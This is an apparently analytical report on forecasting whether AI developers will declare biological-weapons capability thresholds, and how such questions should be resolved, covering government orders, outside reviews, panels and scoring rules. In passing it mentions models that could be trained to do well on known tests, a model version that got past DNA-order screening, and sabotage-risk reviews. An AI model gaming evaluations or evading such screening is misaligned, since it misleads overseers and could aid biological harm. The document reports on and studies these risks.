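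A question that relies on the word "determined" could also resolve incorrectly. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick used the word about safeguards while allowing more access. A resolver who searched for official determinations on Mythos 5 would have found one that suggested less danger.

The order is also weak evidence that the models were more dangerous than their rivals. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted the order lifted. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities, which is hard to explain if capability was the only reason for the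 order.

Politics is another possible explanation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. The government could still have had a real concern, and acted on it more readily because it disliked the company. Mayer Brown thought that the risk to foreign military intelligence had "a factual basis in public record", given reports of the models' offensive abilities.

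The speed of the reversal also affects how questions resolve. Reuters quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release before restricting it three days later. The government then dropped the restriction after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this approach as "volatile". A question about whether the government would issue such an order by a deadline ("by 30 June") would resolve Yes and stay that way after the reversal, while a question about whether an order was in force on a fixed date could resolve No.

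Some government restrictions are requests rather than orders. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models and would have found it difficult to refuse. A question about "government restrictions" needs to specify whether requests like this count.

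### The testing framework that the US government won't publish

The administration has kept its AI rules secret, which makes its next intervention harder for forecasters to predict. The executive order of 2 June allowed the government to classify the process for identifying a "covered frontier model", the kind that the new system reviews. It gave the decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports. At a meeting on 4 August, officials told a handful of technology companies that the government would not release the finished framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* adds that the officials planned a public event to promote it.

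Some of the framework's contents leaked on the same day. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which an attacker could download and use with the least chance of detection.

Outside groups have tried to get the full text. On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department to provide it within 20 business days (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). The dispute over its requests had reached a federal court by 1 September, according to a filing by Protect Democracy (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

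Some of this secrecy is defensible. A detailed list of biological tests could show attackers which steps matter most, and developers could train models to do well on tests they knew in advance. The UK institute withholds details of its tasks to avoid helping attackers, but it still publishes results. The US government could do the same without revealing its test questions.

Forecasters cannot tell whether the framework covers biology. The executive order presents early government access to models mainly as a way to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so a model could be designated "covered" solely for its ability to break into software. A question about whether the NSA director will designate a model would fail the tests of being public and specific. Even if the designation leaked, outsiders could not connect it to a biological threshold.

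### Government support for a developer's rating

A cybersecurity report from the UK AI Security Institute is an example of what a useful government finding could look like. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for both models.

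The test was easier than a real attack because the models had no safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The publication would still make a good resolution source because it names the models, gives the developer's threshold and relies on the agency's own tests. It appeared 89 days after OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra, so a question with a three-month deadline would barely have resolved in time.

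No agency appears to have published an equivalent for biology. The UK institute came closest with its 2025 results, but it did not name a model or endorse any company's rating in them. One reason is that the institute, like the developers, can test biological weapons capability only through harmless substitutes. Another is that OpenAI's High rating in biology is precautionary, and an agency would struggle to verify that the company's uncertainty was justified.

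The institute could still get fairly close. It could repeat its trial of viral-recovery protocols with a named model, publish both groups' success rates without revealing the protocols, and state whether the results support the developer's classification. A forecaster could then compare the developer's judgment with the institute's own experimental findings.

### Agencies that need the developer's cooperation

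Government testers still depend on the companies they test. An agency can download an open model, but it needs the developer's permission to test a closed one before release. Under the executive order, companies can choose whether to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider launch. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. A good biological test also needs a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

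This helps explain why CAISI's published evaluations lean toward Chinese open models. CAISI can obtain them without asking anyone and has no relationship with the developer to protect. But these models have generally been less capable than the best American ones, so the government's public results are weakest for the models most likely to cross a new biological threshold first.

After the June order, Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised staff to help with testing and a significant amount of computing power. This should improve the tests, because 30 days is a short time to learn how to get the best out of a new model. But the agency would be using the company's model, staff and computers, and Anthropic did not promise that anyone would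 publish the results.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may accurately describe the researchers' view, but the report came from the company and concerned cybersecurity safeguards. A resolver should treat a developer's report of an agency's view as a statement by the developer.

Developers can also depend on the government. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that vetting models before release would give the White House enormous leverage over companies whose revenue depends on its approval. It could use that leverage to demand changes unrelated to safety. Under such a system, a government's silence about a model could mean that it tested the model and found nothing worrying, that it made a private deal with the company, that the agency never received access,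 or that officials blocked the report.

### Criteria for a finding, an action and a leak

A question about "the US government's view" of a model combines three different events. An agency can publish a conclusion without restricting anything, restrict a model without explaining why, or reach a private conclusion that someone passes to a journalist. These events need different evidence, so each should have its own question.

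For a published finding, the criteria should require the agency's own judgment about a named model:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI publish a document concluding that a named AI model can significantly help people to develop, produce or use a biological weapon? The agency must base its conclusion on tests that it ran or commissioned. A statement that such tests support a developer's decision to place the model at Critical for biology, or above CB-2, also counts. Test scores without a conclusion, statements about AI models in general, and developers' accounts of the agency's view do not count.

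This excludes the UK institute's 2025 results, which do not identify a model, and its December 2026 report, which is about cybersecurity. The writer could add other agencies but should list them by name, because "any government body" would include publicly funded university researchers and national laboratory employees.

A question about an action should concentrate on legal force and on the reason:

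> During 2027, will a US federal agency issue a legally binding order that restricts the release, export or use of a named AI model and gives biological weapons as a reason? The order counts if the agency, a court or the company that received it publicly confirms that it exists. The reason must appear in the order, in an official statement by the agency or in a government court filing. If the order is not public, quotations from it by two news organisations that have each seen a copy are enough. Requests and voluntary agreements do not count. A later withdrawal does not change the answer.

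The order of 12 June would have met every condition except the one about biological weapons. The request to OpenAI would not have qualified because it was not binding. The rule about quotations is needed because US agencies do not publish "is-informed" letters, so a question that required an official copy might resolve No even after a widely known order. Two news organisations are better than one because Bloomberg and Reuters each left out something useful when they summarised the same letter. A question writer who also wants to forecast government intervention in general can ask a second version without the words about biological weapons.

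Leaks are the hardest to handle. In its simplest form, the question asks what journalists will report:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will at least two of [named news organisations] report that a US or UK government agency has privately concluded that a named AI model can significantly help people develop, produce or use a biological weapon? Each report must rely on the organisation's own sources or on a document its reporters have seen. Reports that officials are concerned or investigating do not count. A later denial does not change the answer.

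Under these rules, Gizmodo's article on CAISI could not have served as a second report because it relied on the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal*'s story would not have counted either, because it described growing concern about biological misuse, not a conclusion about any model. A Yes resolution would show that two newsrooms trusted their sources, but would not prove that the agency had reached the conclusion. Officials sometimes leak to win an argument inside the government, and the dispute over who should test AI models gave several of them a reason to.

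## Using outside reviewers and panels to settle the question

To avoid depending on a single company or agency, a question writer can require several sources to agree, rely on an outside review, appoint a panel, or score forecasters against each other without an official answer. All of these take more work than finding a sentence in a system card, and most still leave the developer some influence over the result.

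### Requiring more than one source

The cheapest option is to accept a declaration from any developer. One silent company can then no longer prevent a Yes, but the result depends on whichever company declares most readily. Suppose that five developers each have a model below the threshold, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly declaring that its model crosses. If their errors are independent:

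Chance of at least one false declaration = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Requiring declarations from two developers reduces this to about 26%, but it also delays a correct Yes. In 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May and OpenAI began treating a model as High on 17 July. A question that accepted precautionary steps would have resolved 56 days later under the two-developer rule. When only two or three companies are close to a threshold, the rule also lets a reluctant company regain some of its power to keep the answer at No. The writer must list which companies' thresholds count as equivalent, because companies define them differently.

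Two developers normally judge two different models, so their agreement is evidence about AI in general. Checking one declaration takes a second opinion on the same model, which is the reason to require a developer plus an outside reviewer. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold. The developer and the reviewer each have a 70% chance of recognising a model that is over it, and a 20% chance of wrongly placing a weaker model there:

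| What a Yes requires | Chance of Yes if the model is over | Chance of Yes if it is not | Chance that the model is over, given a Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Both, judging independently | 49% | 4% | 75% |
| Both, but the reviewer repeats the developer's answer half the time | 59.5% | 12% | 55% |

A Yes is much more convincing when an independent reviewer agrees with the developer, although requiring both to agree misses half of the dangerous models. If the reviewer's judgment follows the developer's half the time, about 70% of the gain in confidence disappears.

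Evaluators' results are likely to be somewhat correlated because they share tests. In the system cards that Epoch AI examined, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the three most common sets was the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, which also assesses models for OpenAI. A reviewer who reruns the same questions will mostly reproduce the developer's result, including any error that comes from the questions measuring the wrong thing.

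The developer also controls access to an unreleased model. If a Yes requires a reviewer's agreement, the developer can make the question resolve No by not inviting a reviewer. A question with four possible answers avoids this: both say the model crosses the threshold, only the developer does, only the reviewer does, or neither does. A fifth answer can cover the case where no review appears.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

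Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of any significantly redacted report on a model above the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the company's directors, can also request a review. Anthropic gave the trust that power on 29 April 2026, and The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not used it.

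Crossing CB-2 would not by itself trigger an outside review. But Anthropic plans such reviews once it meets the threshold for automated research, as it declared in November, so an outside reviewer may still examine the biology sections of its next reports.

Reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. The reviewing organisation and the people doing the work may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal ties to its staff. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic can remove text from the reviewers' copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It can also divide the sections among several reviewers.

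Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers assess whether the report has enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and where they disagree. They also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether the redacted text matters to any disagreement. They must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

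These rules give a resolver a fairly independent second opinion. But Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can keep a conclusion that the reviewers reject. A review that the trust requests may also be private, in which case it can't settle a public question.

### What METR's review would have resolved

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using some non-public material. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the size and wording of an internal survey about how staff used the model, and discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

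METR added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. "Will an outside reviewer agree that the risk is very low?" would therefore have resolved Yes, while "Will an outside reviewer find that Anthropic has shown the risk to be very low?" would have resolved No.

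METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise its report. The later version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A question should specify which version counts, in case a future revision changes the verdict. It should also name the subject of the review, because METR's verdict on automated research does not extend to the separate sections on known and novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk reports.

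Reviewers can also miss a problem that the company has not noticed. In its February report, Anthropic did not consider its contractors' chats, which its biological classifiers were not running on, so a reviewer would not have found this gap by reading the report. Anthropic discovered the gap later and, in August, raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, The Next Web reported.

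Biology has had less of this kind of outside review. The outsiders who examined the Mythos 5.1 decision proposed that an assessor see all the non-public data behind a biological determination, get answers to follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's risk reports as a model.

A question also needs to define "outside". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published an internal review alongside METR's independent one. In August 2026, Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its risk report using internal documents. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published its criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". This was useful disclosure, but Anthropic had still reviewed its own work with its own product. The criteria might read:

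> Within 90 days of Anthropic publishing its conclusion on CB-2 for [named model], will an outside organisation publish a statement agreeing with that conclusion? The organisation must have tested the model or read the unredacted evidence. A statement that the risk is low does not count unless it addresses CB-2. Criticism of Anthropic's evidence does not prevent a Yes. Reviews by Anthropic's staff or AI models do not count.

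### Evaluators who test the models

Other outside groups test a model themselves instead of reviewing the developer's argument. SecureBio says in its principles for this work that it will request versions without safety filters, disclose what access it had and keep control of its analysis. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on condition of a particular result. A developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from a report but cannot have unfavourable findings removed. SecureBio also withholds details that could help an attacker, and it discloses whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

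This is much better than relying on the developer's description of the same tests. Some conflict of interest remains, because an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Time also limits what outside reviewers can settle. SecureBio had one week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, to test early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model beat all the expert human scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets, but the results on longer tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the next model had the highest score yet on three of four knowledge tests. A version without safeguards also found a way past some systems that screen DNA orders, though the method would be inconvenient for an attacker. A resolver could easily settle a question about these scores, but would have to judge separately whether they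 amount to High or Critical.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card includes sections on biology evaluations by SecureBio and the US government's CAISI. When an evaluator has published its own report, the question should use that report, because a developer's summary can leave out the evaluator's caveats.

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

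These evaluators could publish on biology only where their scope covers it, and none of the four organisations specialises in biosecurity. Their good access alone is not a reason to expect a verdict on CB-2 or Critical. Any question deadline should also allow at least a few extra months for publication delays.

### Resolution councils

A resolution council is a small panel that a question's organiser appoints to decide the answer. A council for biological questions might have two biosecurity specialists, one expert in testing AI models and two people who have resolved forecasting questions before. The organiser should choose the members before the question opens, publish their names and allow forecasters to object. The organiser should exclude anyone who has bet on the question, or who works for, holds shares in or takes money from the developer or a close competitor.

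Those rules may exclude many of the best-qualified people, because the field is small. Staff from METR, SecureBio and GovAI helped write *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three organisations have also assessed developers' models, risk reports or policies. An organiser may have to accept members with distant ties to a company and disclose those ties.

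Every member should read the same documents: the question, an archived copy of the safety framework, the declaration, the system card and any outside reviews. Members can use the STREAM standard to check for missing information about what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the decision. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, so a council judging two companies may not have the same evidence for both.

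Council members should write down their answers and reasons before they see anyone else's, so that the first person to speak does not sway the rest. They then discuss the case and vote again in secret, with three votes out of five deciding the answer. They can also vote that the criteria do not settle the question. If that option gets three votes, or if no option does, the organiser annuls the question. Forecasters then have two weeks to point out a factual error or a document the council missed. The council votes once more on any valid appeal, and that decision is final.

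If each member spends eight hours on a case at $150 an hour:

Cost = 5 × 8 × $150 = $6,000

That is expensive for one question with few forecasters, but more reasonable for a council that covers a series of questions and meets only when someone disputes a resolution.

Voting makes a panel more accurate if its members make different mistakes. If each member is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of a five-member panel is right about 84% of the time. But if a system card omits an important result, all five may make the same mistake.

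The council's task matters more than its size. If it decides only whether a statement meets the criteria, it can prevent a biased reading, but the developer still chooses what to declare. If it decides whether a model crosses the CB-2 threshold, the developer no longer controls the answer directly, but the members have to make a difficult scientific judgment, probably with less information than the developer and no more than a well-read forecaster. Most organisers should limit a council to judging statements unless its members can see non-public test results.

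### Scoring forecasters without an observed outcome

Nobody may ever observe how much a particular model would help a real weapons team. Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward careful forecasts on such questions. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed it in 2021. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and scores each person against the other group:

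Score = (own forecast − median forecast of the other group)²

Lower scores are better. If people expect the other group to work hard at finding the true probability, their best prediction of that group's median is usually their own careful estimate.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known. People scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive. In another study, two groups of highly skilled forecasters separately estimated how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save, and reached similar answers. The method can therefore give consistent results, but nobody could check whether those answers were correct.

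The method works badly for someone who knows something the others do not. Suppose an evaluator has seen an unpublished test and puts the chance of significant uplift at 80%, but expects the other group's median to be 30%. If that expectation is right, an honest forecast receives a penalty of (0.80 − 0.30)² = 0.25, while a forecast of 30% receives none. This is a serious weakness for questions on AI and biological weapons, because developers hold much of the best evidence privately.

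Self-resolving markets try to make better use of private information. In the design that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen published in 2023, people give probabilities one after another and can see all the earlier ones. After each report, the market has some chance of closing. The final report, *q*, then stands in for the true answer, and the organiser scores most of the earlier reports, *p*, against it:

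Score = *q* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)

Higher scores are better, and the score is highest when *p* equals *q*. If the final report is 60%, an earlier report of 60% scores about −0.67 and one of 30% scores about −0.87. An evaluator with private evidence can now gain by reporting it, because later evaluators can learn from the change and move in the same direction.

Srinivasan and colleagues' main result is a mathematical proof that, under their assumptions, honest reporting is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest. Real forecasters may not trust one another to be honest. The last few people also receive a fixed payment, because nobody with more information reports after them to provide a fair score. Someone with shares in the developer could therefore give a misleading final report without losing any of that payment, although the random closing time makes this hard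 to plan.

Neither method needs a declaration from the developer, so the developer cannot change the result by choosing softer wording, though it can still influence forecasters through the test results it publishes. An organiser should present the result as a forecast, not as a finding that the model is dangerous. The forecast would be most useful alongside an ordinary question about a declaration, because a large difference between the two forecasts would suggest that forecasters distrust the developer's judgment or expect it to stay silent.

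### A checklist for an ambiguous declaration

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, has a threshold for novel biological weapons. A question asks whether Larkfield will state by 30 June 2027 that a named model crosses this threshold, or that it is treating a named model as crossing it. New safeguards alone do not count.

On 28 June, Larkfield publishes a system card for a model named L-4. Larkfield writes in the summary that it has "not determined" that L-4 crosses the threshold, but forty pages later writes that it is "handling L-4 as an above-threshold model" until it finishes further tests. On 9 July, an outside evaluator concludes that L-4 probably does not cross the threshold. Three days later, Larkfield posts that it had meant only to describe extra safeguards.

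| What the resolver should do | Application to L-4 |
|---|---|
| Archive each document and record when it became public | The system card met the deadline; the evaluator's report and Larkfield's post did not |
| List the conditions in the question before interpreting the declaration | Larkfield must name a model and state, by 30 June, that it crosses or that Larkfield is treating it as crossing |
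| Compare the threshold with the one in the question | Larkfield has not changed it, so no successor clause applies |
| Read the whole document and separate findings, precautions and safeguards | The summary contains no finding that L-4 crosses; the later passage describes a precaution |
| Check whether the passages really conflict | They do not, because a company can treat a model as crossing without determining that it does |
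| Decide whether outside reviews are relevant | The evaluator addressed L-4's capability, but the question is about Larkfield's statement |
| Be cautious about explanations after the deadline | Larkfield may regret its wording, and its post does not fit what it wrote in June |
| Write out the best case for the other answer | "Handling" might refer only to safeguards, but "as an above-threshold model" describes how Larkfield is classifying L-4 |
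| Publish the answer and reasons, and allow an appeal | Yes; if a forecaster appeals, the council decides |

Telling a developer's findings from its precautions often takes the most judgment. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-science model, OpenAI wrote that the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". This sounds firmer than "treating as High", but it describes the evaluations, and OpenAI does not classify models on test scores alone. A resolver who needs a determination should look for a sentence that states the company's conclusion about the model.

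Small changes in Larkfield's wording would also change the answer. If it had written only that it was "applying above-threshold protections to L-4", the question should resolve No, because the criteria do not count new safeguards alone.

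## Estimating whether a declaration will come, and what it shows about the risk

Forecasters have to estimate whether a developer will make a declaration before there is any statement to read, and people have had few chances to practise this. The largest recorded attempt is the survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, which included the question about OpenAI and CBRN risk. AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

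### The 2025 survey

The organisers took answers from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They asked whether four of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent gave these chances:

| Risk | Change | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
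| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Annulled | None |
| CBRN | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would have earned by answering 50% every time. That sounds poor, but it could easily have been bad luck. If the medians had been exactly right and the three events independent:

Chance that all three resolve Yes = 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 12%

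A perfectly calibrated group would see this result about one time in eight. All three events were decisions by one company in one year, so they weren't independent, which makes three Yes answers together even more likely.

Epoch AI blamed the low CBRN forecast partly on respondents overrating OpenAI's incentive to underreport. It considered this error minor, because the same incentive should have affected the cybersecurity and autonomy forecasts, which turned out well. This argument is not fully convincing, because a Medium rating placed very little burden on OpenAI, whereas a High rating meant that a released model should have protections. Respondents therefore had good reason to expect OpenAI to be more reluctant to declare High.

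Epoch AI's main explanation was that respondents had underrated biological uplift. As support, it cited a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which most of the experts and top forecasters did not expect AI to match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Those surveyed were clearly wrong about the test, but the results of Active Site's laboratory trial make that weaker evidence that they were wrong about uplift.

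Respondents may also have wrongly assumed that OpenAI would declare High only if it was convinced a model had reached that level, a mistake that Epoch AI does not discuss. In July 2025, OpenAI declared High as a precaution.

### How the CBRN question came to resolve Yes

In May 2025, before they decided on Yes, the organisers announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) that the question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework tracked these risks differently. The change did not affect the cybersecurity and autonomy questions, because two OpenAI systems, Deep Research and o3-mini, had already reached Medium under the old framework.

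The organisers had changed the CBRN answer to Yes by the time they published the results. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland was in charge of these decisions and the scoring method, and so stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Respondents could no longer change their answers, so the reversal affected only whether they received a score.

To resolve the question Yes, the organisers had to read it generously, accepting a rating on OpenAI's new scale in place of a pre-mitigation score and a precaution in place of a finding. Both readings are defensible, though their answer in May was defensible too.

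The survey organisers resolved the question Yes, but Metaculus apparently did not. Its matching question stayed open until 31 December 2025. In mid-2025, nine forecasters had a combined forecast of 40%, with a range of 25% to 65%. In July 2026, six months after the scheduled resolution date, the question still showed a 10% chance and no result. The persuasion question also had no result and showed 15%. The questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy had both resolved Yes.

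A fall to 10% would be strange if forecasters were thinking only about the model, because OpenAI had announced its High decision well before the question closed. They may have expected Metaculus to reject a rating on the new scale. With so few forecasters, though, one or two could have moved the figure. A 10% forecast would score 0.81 under the survey's answer and 0.01 if the question resolved No, so the score would depend more on who resolved the question than on what the forecaster knew about biology.

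### Other forecasts of declarations

A group of Harvard students did much better than the survey on the same question. Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* records ten forecasters who gave a 65% chance of a High CBRN rating and a 90% chance of a Medium cybersecurity rating. Their round ran from 9 to 17 February 2025, according to Metaculus. If resolved the way the survey was, these forecasts would score 0.12 and 0.01. The students had at least 20 days' more information than the survey respondents, about a third of whom had answered before OpenAI announced o3. They may also have been more worried about AI.

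An early copy of the Manifold market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* shows 27 traders and a 72% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 model in 2025. After the May activation, the market stood at 89%, with 36 traders. Traders had correctly expected Anthropic to act, but because of the "without hedging" condition, they still could not be sure the market would resolve Yes.

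Traders were also right about the next level, ASL-4. In January 2025, nine people on Manifold gave a 6% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-4 model by the end of the year. It didn't, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.004.

The worst miss was on Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), which had only one forecaster. The question opened on 1 July 2025, and the forecaster expected OpenAI to report High on biology and chemistry on 14 April 2026 and Critical on 16 August 2027. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High 16 days after the question opened, about nine months earlier than forecast.

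That forecaster had a strong clue in OpenAI's June warning about its coming models, which Nolan reported in *Fortune* in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (2025). Before that, OpenAI had predicted in its system card for Deep Research that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future", as Binksmith and colleagues noted in May.

Forecasters have also considered declarations that would hurt a company more. In September 2023, the Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether leading developers would pause training by the end of 2024 because of a dangerous capability. The question resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

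An official act can fail to meet a question's criteria because it comes a few days too late. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government issued its export-control order on Anthropic's models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

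This record is too small to show whether people generally underestimate the chance of a declaration. Most of these questions concern two companies in 2025, several had ten forecasters or fewer, and the survey and the students were predicting the same event. The record does suggest that forecasters should take a developer's warnings about its next models seriously, since OpenAI gave two before its High decision.

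### Three estimates behind one forecast

A forecaster can avoid some of these mistakes by making three separate estimates. They are the chance that the model really is over the threshold ("capable"), the chance that the developer declares it if so, and the chance that the developer declares it anyway if not:

P(declaration) = P(capable) × P(declares if capable) + P(not capable) × P(declares if not capable)

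Suppose that a model has a 40% chance of being capable. The developer would declare a capable model 80% of the time, and would declare a model that is not capable 25% of the time, as a precaution:

P(declaration) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.32 + 0.15 = 47%

About a third of the expected declarations (0.15 out of 0.47) come from models below the threshold. A forecaster who left out these precautionary declarations would have answered 32% instead of 47%.

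This may be what happened in the 2025 survey. Imagine a respondent who thought there was a 30% chance of a capable model, an 80% chance that OpenAI would declare it, and an 8% chance of a declaration without the capability:

P(declaration) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.08 ≈ 30%

If the same respondent had given OpenAI a 50% chance of declaring as a precaution, the forecast would have been 59%. The respondent could have been right about both biology and OpenAI's willingness to report, and still have made a forecast that was far too low. The survey did not collect these separate estimates, so nobody can tell how many respondents reasoned this way.

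Forecasters should estimate the chance that a model is capable from test results, outside evaluations and, above all, trials with people. AI reached high benchmark scores much earlier than experts expected, but the evidence that models help people in a laboratory is weaker than those scores alone would suggest.

The chance that a developer declares a capable model depends on whether it runs the right tests, recognises the result, and is willing to publish. Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* could resolve Yes on internal experiments with a private model, but one user doubted that a company would publicly announce such a capability. This doubt has proved too strong for the lower thresholds, though it may be more reasonable for the upper ones, where a declaration would be more of a burden.

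For the chance of a declaration without the capability, the best guide is what the developer did the last time it was unsure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen precaution at the lower level. At the upper level, Anthropic judged at least four models in 2026 to be below CB-2: Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. A simple rule for events that have not happened yet, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a starting point for the next model:

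P(next model is declared over CB-2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 17%

The rule wrongly treats the four models as similar cases, since each new model tends to be stronger than the last. A forecaster should raise the figure for a model that advances the frontier and lower it for a minor update.

The question's wording also changes the estimates. If it requires a firm finding, precautions no longer count, and both chances of a declaration fall sharply. If it accepts several thresholds, each needs its own calculation. For example, FutureSearch's 78% forecast of a next-tier event at Anthropic rests mainly on automated AI research. If biology accounted for 10 percentage points of that, a Yes would have at most about a 13% chance of being about biology (10 ÷ 78).

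FutureSearch also usefully considers when Anthropic could announce that it has activated safeguards. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive monitoring of its internal development in place by 1 January 2027, and its next risk report is due around February. Either could be an occasion for the announcement. For a question about CB-2, a forecaster should similarly count the system cards and risk reports likely to appear before the deadline, because a developer that publishes nothing in that period can't cause the question to resolve Yes, whatever its models can do.

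### Learning from a declaration, and from silence

The same three estimates show how much a declaration should change someone's mind. By Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a cause after seeing its effect:

P(capable, given a declaration) = P(capable) × P(declares if capable) ÷ P(declaration)

In the first example, this is 0.32 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 68%. The declaration raises the probability that the model has the capability from 40% to 68%, but still leaves almost a one-in-three chance that the model is below the threshold.

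Now suppose that the developer is more cautious and declares 60% of the time when the model is not capable:

P(declaration) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 68%

P(capable, given a declaration) = 0.32 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 47%

The declaration has become much more likely, but it now raises belief only from 40% to 47%. (The two developers' figures happen to be almost mirror images, 47% and 68% for one and 68% and 47% for the other, but they measure different things.)

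The absence of a declaration is evidence as well. With the first developer, a capable model goes undeclared with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and a model that is not capable does so with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45:

P(capable, given no declaration) = 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.45) ≈ 15%

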